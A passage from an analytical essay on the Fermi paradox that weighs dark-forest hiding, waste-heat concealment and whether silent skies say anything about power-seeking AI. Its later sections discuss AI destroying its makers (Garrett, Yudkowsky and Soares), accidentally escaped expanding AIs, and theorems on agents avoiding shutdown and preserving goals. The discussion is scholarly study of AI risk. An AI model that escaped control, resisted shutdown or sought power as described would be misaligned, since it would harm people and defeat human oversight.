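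Ou's simulations support hiding more strongly than striking. In the first, civilizations pass their habits on to their successors. With the standard settings, the share that broadcast fell from 70 percent to at most 5 percent in every run. The habit of striking on sight also died out, because most victims had not noticed their attackers, and striking exposed the attackers to others. In the second simulation, civilizations grow and weigh the risks. They struck 68 percent of the civilizations they found that were at most a fifth of their size, but only 1 percent of their equals. These results depend on settings Ou chose, and first strikes nearly ended when striking took 100 times the resources.

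### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that interstellar attacks would be rare. An attacker must identify the right targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by any third civilization. If it is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that something goes wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. Korhonen estimates from nuclear strategy that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything an attacker has would deter it.

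The attacker's information would also be out of date. Even if the galaxy held a million civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attack at nearly the speed of light would arrive 400 years after the light that prompted it had left. By then, the victims might have built colonies that could survive and retaliate. Five thousand survivors whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700, which would require 2 percent growth.)

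Dam examines how much an attacker must assume about civilizations it hasn't found. In one example, a civilization faces a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else intervenes, striking gives it an expected 2.63 periods of survival out of three, compared with 1.91 for doing nothing. Striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen civilization intervenes is at most 44.5 percent. With 200 further periods, that limit falls to 3.9 percent. Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint, because unseen civilizations could make any choice turn out badly.

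In *The dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who would exterminate anyone if every civilization is hiding. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) offers a possible answer. In one of its games, many civilizations want a newcomer gone, but each would prefer that another carry out the attack. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what an attacker loses by attacking and v is what it gains from being rid of the newcomer. An attack is therefore almost certain if c is much smaller than v.

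*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) argues that hostility would be rare. Settlements around other stars would escape the home planet's control almost immediately, so a civilization would have to learn to cooperate with equals before it expanded. But even rare hostility could be dangerous, because if only one civilization in 10,000 were hostile, a galaxy with a million civilizations would contain 100 attackers.

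### Whether a civilization could hide in time

A civilization can't hide the planet it comes from. The Earth's air has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for about two billion years. Light from that time has already crossed the galaxy, so astronomers anywhere in it have had ample time to detect the oxygen. Smith objects that Liu seems to have overlooked very powerful telescopes.

A civilization that feared future rivals would do best to destroy planets with life before they produced a civilization that could fight back. Korhonen points out that a hostile civilization a billion years old could have placed automated sentinels in most star systems by now, and that it would be making a serious mistake if it waited for its victims to develop technology. Attackers might still wait if planets with life were very common and civilizations very rare, but they would then have to watch all those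 planets closely.

New civilizations tend to reveal themselves before they know of any danger. Humans had been broadcasting for decades when Brin wrote his survey. The newcomers in Ou's second simulation also start out broadcasting, and typically only 13 percent survive the first 100 steps. Sandberg and colleagues count deliberate concealment among the explanations that work only if they are extremely reliable. If newcomers can't hide reliably, then someone must destroy them quickly for this explanation to account for the absence of visible astroengineering.

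### Why hunters would have to expand

Suppose the nearest hunters are 200 light-years away, and a newcomer starts sending out probes at a tenth of the speed of light as soon as it becomes visible. By the time the attack arrives 400 years later, the probes have travelled 40 light-years. About 640 target systems lie within that distance, at the density Ivliev assumed for quiet expansion. To stop a newcomer at its first star, hunters would need weapons close to every star where a civilization might arise, so they would have to spread through the galaxy first, as Brin's probes do.

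A hunter with such a network would have little to fear in its own galaxy. It would be close to Bostrom's singleton and would have every reason to start using the starlight. A dark forest therefore lasts only while many civilizations can destroy others but none can win control of the galaxy. If winners usually surrounded nearly all their galaxy's stars with warm swarms, the survey by Griffith and colleagues would imply that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 has had a winner. Either these contests almost never end, or the winners still hide, perhaps from other galaxies, or hardly any galaxies have had competing civilizations.

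Spreading out may also protect a civilization better than hiding in one place. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear arsenal. A civilization on one planet might not survive a few such hits. But if an attack on each star system has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, a civilization with 44 systems has less than a 1 percent chance of losing them all. Expansion therefore lowers ρ_D in the first payoff table, which weakens the reason to hide.

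An enemy that found one settlement might be able to trace the others, so their chances of survival may not be independent. The settlements could also become enemies. Korhonen suggests that a civilization's own relatives may be its greatest danger, because they compete for the same kinds of places. An agent that could not trust its distant copies would have a reason to stay at home. If it could trust them, it would be safest with many hidden backups, so it would expand but keep quiet out of fear.

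### What it costs to hide heat

Dam assumes that anything that can act takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, so others can in principle detect it. A civilization could make its heat harder to detect by releasing it at a lower temperature, sending it in a chosen direction or producing less of it.

A sphere around the Sun would need a radius of about half a light-year to cool to 3 kelvin, cold enough to blend into the microwave background. This radius includes the extra area needed to shed the background radiation the sphere absorbs. At the density implied by Wright's estimate for a thicker shell, even a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would need more than a quarter of the Sun's mass. WISE could not detect the sphere's heat, but from 100 light-years away the sphere would look like a starless disk about as wide as the full Moon.

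A swarm could use mirrors to direct its waste heat towards one part of the sky. But they can't make a warm surface look brighter than it is, so sending all the heat into 1 percent of the sky takes 100 times the radiating area or a surface about 3.2 times as hot. With the same area, a swarm at 300 kelvin would have to run at about 950 kelvin, and the most work it could get from sunlight would fall from 95 to 84 percent of the energy collected. A laser could not replace the mirrors, because it carries away very little of the entropy the swarm must get rid of.

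Losing about a ninth of the available work is tolerable, but choosing where to point the heat is a bigger problem. On average, 1 percent of the sky contains about a billion of the galaxy's stars, and anyone in the beam would see the source as 100 times brighter. Pointing it out of the galaxy's disk would avoid most stars, but the civilization is hiding because it doesn't know where its enemies are. The star would also look dimmer from any direction in which the collectors blocked its light.

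The simplest way to hide is to use little energy, but this gives up almost everything that expansion offers. A civilization on an Earth-like planet could use about 100 times as much power as humanity does and brighten the planet's infrared glow by only about 1 percent, but that power is only about one part in 200 billion of the Sun's output. A civilization that feared attack would have to hide from the best telescopes anyone might ever have. This is much harder than hiding from human astronomers, who can't yet recognize a swarm that captures 1 percent of a star's light.

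### What could distinguish hiding from absence

The sky would be silent whether civilizations were perfectly hidden or absent, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't be used to decide which is more likely. Ou also concludes that we can't identify the cause of the silence from the silence alone. Support for hiding has to come from something that an empty galaxy would not contain.

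Waste heat directed away from the crowded disk of a galaxy would be good evidence of hiding, because a civilization that wasn't hiding would have little reason to build the mirrors needed to redirect it. Waste heat at a very low temperature would be more ambiguous, since an agent might choose low temperatures to compute more efficiently. An automated sentinel in the solar system would support the version of the hiding hypothesis that includes hunters, as would a distant technological signal that stopped just after a burst of energy at the same place.

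Planets with life offer another test of whether hunters exist. If astronomers found many that were older than the Earth and undisturbed, early attacks would look unlikely, although hunters might still be waiting for technology to appear. If they found that nearby planets had repeatedly lost their life with no natural cause, the case for hunters would be much stronger.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence about whether such hunters exist. Our radio signals have been travelling for about a century, so only hunters within roughly 50 light-years could have received them and hit us by now. If they had, nobody would be here to notice, so the weight of this evidence also depends on the disputed rules for reasoning about observers.

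Finding a civilization nearby would be evidence against a galaxy full of civilizations that attack any others they find. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that this would suggest that many others exist unseen and that something keeps them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, they could avoid the Hobbesian trap. But Korhonen warns that an advanced civilization might imitate a weaker one to lure attackers into the open, so the neighbour could be a decoy.

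## Whether alien civilizations are a fair sample for artificial agents

The convergence thesis is about agents with almost any final goal. Alien civilizations would have started as living species, with whatever goals evolution gave them, so they are a narrow sample of the agents that the thesis covers. If we knew that thousands of civilizations had arisen in our galaxy and none had expanded, we would have learned a good deal about evolved species and the machines they build. We would still need a further argument to apply that evidence to an AI with arbitrary goals.

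### Whether evolved species are especially likely to expand

Natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, and moving into empty territory is one way to do that. Evolved species might therefore be more likely to expand than agents with other origins. If so, finding that evolved species didn't expand would be strong evidence that other agents don't either. If fewer than 1 percent of evolved civilizations expanded, and other agents were no more likely to do so, the claim that advanced agents expand would be false for both groups.

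But evolved species could also be less likely to expand than other agents. Selection gave humans a desire for food, sex, company and status, but no general desire for as many descendants as possible. People with contraception often choose small families. In *The Great Filter hypothesis*, Dougan (2026) expects the same of aliens, arguing that a species without predators evolves to have fewer young and that its population shrinks once it has medicine and contraception.

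Evolved creatures have many competing desires, most of which they can satisfy without expanding. A machine with a single goal that it could never completely achieve would have fewer reasons to stop expanding. A galaxy full of species content to stay home would therefore be weak evidence about whether such a machine would expand, unless those species had also built such machines.

Dougan thinks the silence shows that machines will not become conscious, because if they did, we would see them colonizing the universe. But Bostrom's argument for expansion requires only goals and the ability to pursue them, not consciousness. An unconscious machine that surrounded stars with collectors would be just as visible as a conscious one.

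### Machines without natural selection

In the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that biological intelligence is probably a brief phase. Machines might overtake humans within a century or two and then last for billions of years, so any aliens we detected would probably be machines. Natural selection may have made the makers of such machines aggressive, but Rees and Livio argue that the machines would develop without it and "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", and that they might lead quiet, contemplative lives.

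This is a good reason not to assume that advanced agents expand. But like Ćirković's case for compact civilizations, it doesn't rebut the convergence thesis, which doesn't rely on biological drives. If machines usually stay quiet anyway, the expansion claim is false for the agents it describes. Rees and Livio suggest that machines might be quiet, but they still recommend looking for Dyson spheres.

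*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* similarly argues that what is rational depends on an agent's goals, and that an AI with no desire for prestige might still want to observe rare living worlds.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to estimate how likely machines are to be the main form of intelligence in space by running the Drake equation many times with randomly drawn values, separately for biological and artificial civilizations. De Visscher assumed that fewer species would produce an AI capable of interstellar communication than would develop such communication themselves, but that the AIs would last longer, with a median lifetime of a million years instead of a thousand.

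In 48 percent of the runs, the Milky Way contained at least one detectable AI. In 16 percent it contained only biological civilizations, and in 36 percent it contained neither. The observable universe contained at least one detectable AI in 99.5 percent of runs. These results largely leave out the extremely low chances of life that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had allowed. When De Visscher made life much less likely, the universe was empty in about 70 percent of runs, but AI was still five times as likely as biology to be the main form of intelligence.

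If this is roughly right, aliens are a better sample than they first appeared, because what we see in the sky is mainly evidence about machines. De Visscher nevertheless expects us to see nothing, because the AIs would spread quickly and store backups far apart but avoid detectable signals as a waste of resources. That is plausible for radio, but much less so for waste heat, which even an efficient machine must give off if it uses a lot of energy. De Visscher also expects AIs to merge whenever they meet, which would leave no rogue AI for us to detect. But a rogue AI could surround many stars before it met another AI.

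### Expansion by accident

Olson pointed out that even a peaceful species could carelessly build a superintelligence that expands. A galaxy of peaceful species would therefore still test the claim that advanced agents expand. Olson follows Omohundro and Bostrom in assuming that a superintelligent AI would tend to expand and acquire resources unless its designers took great care to prevent this. Olson suggests that such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

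Even if a civilization had only a one-in-a-million chance each year of accidentally building an AI that escaped and expanded, it would have a 63 percent chance of doing so over a million years. Avoiding this would require either a lasting decision not to build such AIs or some authority that could stop everyone from building them.

A machine that escaped by accident would also test the convergence thesis better than a deliberate expansion would, because nobody would have intended its goals. Settlers and obedient machines would carry the goals of the species that sent them, which evolution may have shaped. If many escaped machines had existed and none had expanded, that would be strong evidence that unintended goals don't usually lead to expansion.

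But Olson's argument does not independently support the expansion claim, because it assumes that a careless superintelligence would usually expand. It does predict that if technological civilizations were common and some were careless, we should see the results, unless the machines travelled so fast that they usually arrived soon after their light did.

### AI as the Great Filter

Several writers have suggested that we see no signs of alien civilizations because AI ends them early. The best-known version of this argument is the astronomer Michael Garrett's *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI can improve very quickly because it mainly requires data and computing power, while settling other planets also requires a lot of energy, new materials and solutions to medical problems. Dangerous AI should therefore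 arrive while a civilization still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy it.

Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy the civilization that built it. Rival groups might put AI in charge of their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its machines. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

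Garrett estimates that civilizations would then remain detectable by radio for only about 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation reduces to

N ≈ 0.01 × L

where L is again a civilization's detectable lifetime in years. This gives one or two civilizations in the whole galaxy at any time, few enough that radio searches could easily have missed them.

The same numbers make the missing heat harder to explain. They imply that a new civilization arises in the galaxy every century, which would add up to 50 million over five billion years. Unless each had less than about a one-in-70-million chance of leading to an expanding machine, at least one probably would have done so. Short-lived civilizations are hard for radio astronomers to detect, but a swarm that machines kept in repair could outlast its builders by billions of years.

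Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that although the limit of 100 to 200 years might apply to living civilizations, any machines that replaced them should themselves show up in searches. One reader adds that it makes little sense for an AI to be good at space technology and never explore space. Another doubts Garrett's proposal that settling other planets would make a civilization safer, because a superintelligent AI could reach the settlements before the settlers did.

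Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. He treats the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations as further evidence for a filter that stops civilizations within a few centuries. Their absence may be evidence for some filter, but it doesn't favour AI over other candidates, such as the difficulty of starting life. Garrett's superintelligence is a particularly poor candidate for the filter, because an AI that killed its makers to free up energy and space would have the same motive to use other stars.

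*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter cannot explain the silence if it strikes after a civilization has self-replicating probes, since the probes would carry on after the civilization was gone. A nuclear war avoids this problem if it happens before the probes exist. The probes need AI to work, so AI would come first and could destroy a civilization before it launched any. For this to explain the silence, the AI would have to be dangerous enough to end the civilization but still unable to survive without it, and nearly every civilization would have to destroy itself while its AI was at that stage.

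### What the silence implies about dangerous AI

The missing heat is evidence about whether anyone expands, but not directly about who survives. Among civilizations that build advanced AI, let k be the share that their AI destroys. Let a be the chance that such an AI then expands, and b the chance that a surviving civilization or its AI expands. The share that leads to expansion is

q = k × a + (1 − k) × b

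If AIs that destroy their makers are as likely to surround stars with structures as civilizations that survive, we can't infer from the absence of visible astroengineering how often AI destroys its makers.

The share of civilizations that AI destroys affects how likely we are to see no astroengineering if destructive AIs and surviving civilizations expand at different rates. Suppose ten civilizations in our galaxy have built advanced AI, and that AI destroys 90 percent of its makers in one possible world and 10 percent in another. If destructive AIs never expand and survivors expand half the time, an absence of visible astroengineering is over 230 times as likely in the more dangerous world. If destructive AIs expand half the time and survivors never do, that absence is more likely in the safer world by the same factor.

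| Scenario | How well it fits the missing heat |
|---|---|
| Civilizations are common, and their AI usually destroys them and then captures starlight | Badly |
| Civilizations are common, survive AI and usually capture starlight | Badly |
| Civilizations are common, and their AI usually destroys them and then stops or breaks down | Well |
| Civilizations are common, and their AI spreads but captures little starlight | Well |
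| Civilizations are rare enough that none has arisen nearby, and their AI expands at close to the speed of light | Well |
| Civilizations almost never arise, whatever their AI would do | Well |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story in which an AI wipes out humanity and then spreads into space for its resources. Some readers have asked why, if this is the usual result of building advanced AI, nobody has seen a Dyson sphere. This objection is serious for anyone who believes civilizations are common nearby, but much weaker for someone who thinks they are rare. It hardly affects the warning about humanity, because an AI could kill everyone by accident and have neither the ability nor the wish to do much afterwards.

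### Agents with randomly drawn desires

Philosophers have also studied the convergence thesis without evidence about aliens. They imagine an agent whose goals are completely unknown, treat those goals as a random draw from all possible goals, and calculate what the agent would probably do.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes this approach with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. Her desires assign a number to every possible history of the world, and she chooses the action with the highest expected number. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect her to like one history more than another, that she is as likely to rate a history a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and that her opinion of one history gives no evidence about her opinion of the others.

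On these assumptions, Gallow proves that for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. If she has n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her favourite. If we treat staying at home, expanding a little and expanding without limit as three single actions, each has at least a 25 percent chance, so unlimited expansion has at most a 50 percent chance. The expansion claim, which is about "almost any agent", requires a much higher probability.

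Even if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to make some choices than others. If her ratings follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose actions with more predictable results, because the rating of an uncertain action is an average over its possible results and so is less likely to be extreme. This might count against expansion, since sending copies of oneself across a galaxy for millions of years has very unpredictable results. Gallow also finds that in many decisions Sia would probably keep her existing desires, and that she tends to favour actions that give her more choices later. But he finds no general tendency to acquire resources or better technology.

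The tendency to keep options open looks most like support for expansion. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia sees a new prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With 100 prizes, the first has only a 1 percent chance of being her favourite, so she will almost certainly wait. Similarly, an agent that sends out probes can decide later what to do with the stars they reach. But keeping more choices open can be dangerous. Gallow shows that the same tendency would lead Sia to play Russian roulette if she could make further choices only by surviving the rounds.

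The result also depends on how we count the options. Suppose Sia has one way to stay at home and 999 ways to expand, all with certain outcomes. If her desires are random, she has a 99.9 percent chance of preferring one of the ways to expand. If she could also stay at home and run any of a million virtual worlds, and we count each as a separate outcome, the chance that she prefers to expand falls to about 0.1 percent. But more stars would let her run more virtual worlds, so counting options doesn't clearly favour either side.

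Thorstad uses a similar example against a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which implies that most reward functions favour keeping options open and hence avoiding shutdown. Designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but by the logic of the theorem, most agents should want to go there. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, we can no longer infer much by counting states. Gallow's assumption that Sia rates each history independently has the same weakness, because real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly.

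Gallow's finding about stable desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, we have less reason to expect an agent to follow one policy for the millions of years it would take to fill a galaxy.

### Random agents and the pursuit of power

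The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the convergence thesis. He defines power as the range of results an agent could bring about, where a result can be a mixture of outcomes with different probabilities. His random agents also maximize expected utility, but he makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how their goals are drawn.

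Tarsney compares two positions an agent could be in. If the only difference is that one offers everything the other does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Energy and computing power might extend an agent's abilities in this way, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

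These results don't contradict Gallow's, because Tarsney compares positions in which the agent gives up nothing to gain power. Gallow remarks that birthday candles would also be useful to have if an agent could get them without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that an agent with something to gain from more power may give something up or take a risk to get it. But he accepts that real choices usually close off some possibilities. An agent that sends out probes, for example, can no longer have a galaxy that it has left alone.

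When each position offers something the other lacks, we often can't predict which one a random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with all the others will choose the first position, to avoid that outcome completely. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, where its chance of success is 25 percent instead of 11. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer in every such case.

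The prediction is stronger when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Bostrom's singleton might be in this position. Even then, the agent will compare this power with what it already has. Suppose it rates the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If it already expects 0.1, it should accept up to a 90 percent risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power. If it already expects 0.999, it should accept at most a 0.1 percent risk. An agent that is easy to please may therefore be content with its own planet.

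A powerful agent also need not use its power visibly. With probes in every star system, it could have an enormous range of options while leaving the stars uncovered. Tarsney's results are stronger evidence that agents would pursue options than that they would capture starlight, and he doesn't estimate how many random agents would accept the drawbacks of either.

Real AIs would not get their goals at random. Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He rates helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers is mathematically simple, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. An AI's goals depend on how its makers design and train it, so we could know everything about agents with random goals and still not know how the AIs that civilizations actually build would behave. Alien AIs could be a more useful sample, since evolved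 species would have built them for their own purposes, as humans do.

### How few trials there may have been

Humanity has not yet built an artificial agent that could settle other stars, and we don't know whether any other civilization has. If none has, the sky would look natural even if every such agent would expand once built.

Suppose some number of advanced agents have existed where we could have seen them expand, they acted independently, and none expanded. The rule that astronomers use to set limits on galaxies then gives these 95 percent upper limits on the share of such agents that expand:

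| Agents that could have expanded | Upper limit on the share that do |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The last row applies only if each of the 100,000 galaxies in the largest survey contained one advanced agent. The survey checked whether each galaxy has an expanding civilization, but there may have been no advanced agents in any of them. In that case, the lack of expansion wouldn't show that such agents tend not to expand.

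The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a universe with many civilizations like ours, so someone who accepts it has a reason to think there have been many trials, though not necessarily nearby. Without SIA, we would need evidence of the agents themselves. To count a trial in which an agent declined to expand, astronomers would have to find a civilization, existing or extinct, that had built an advanced AI with the means and time to expand.
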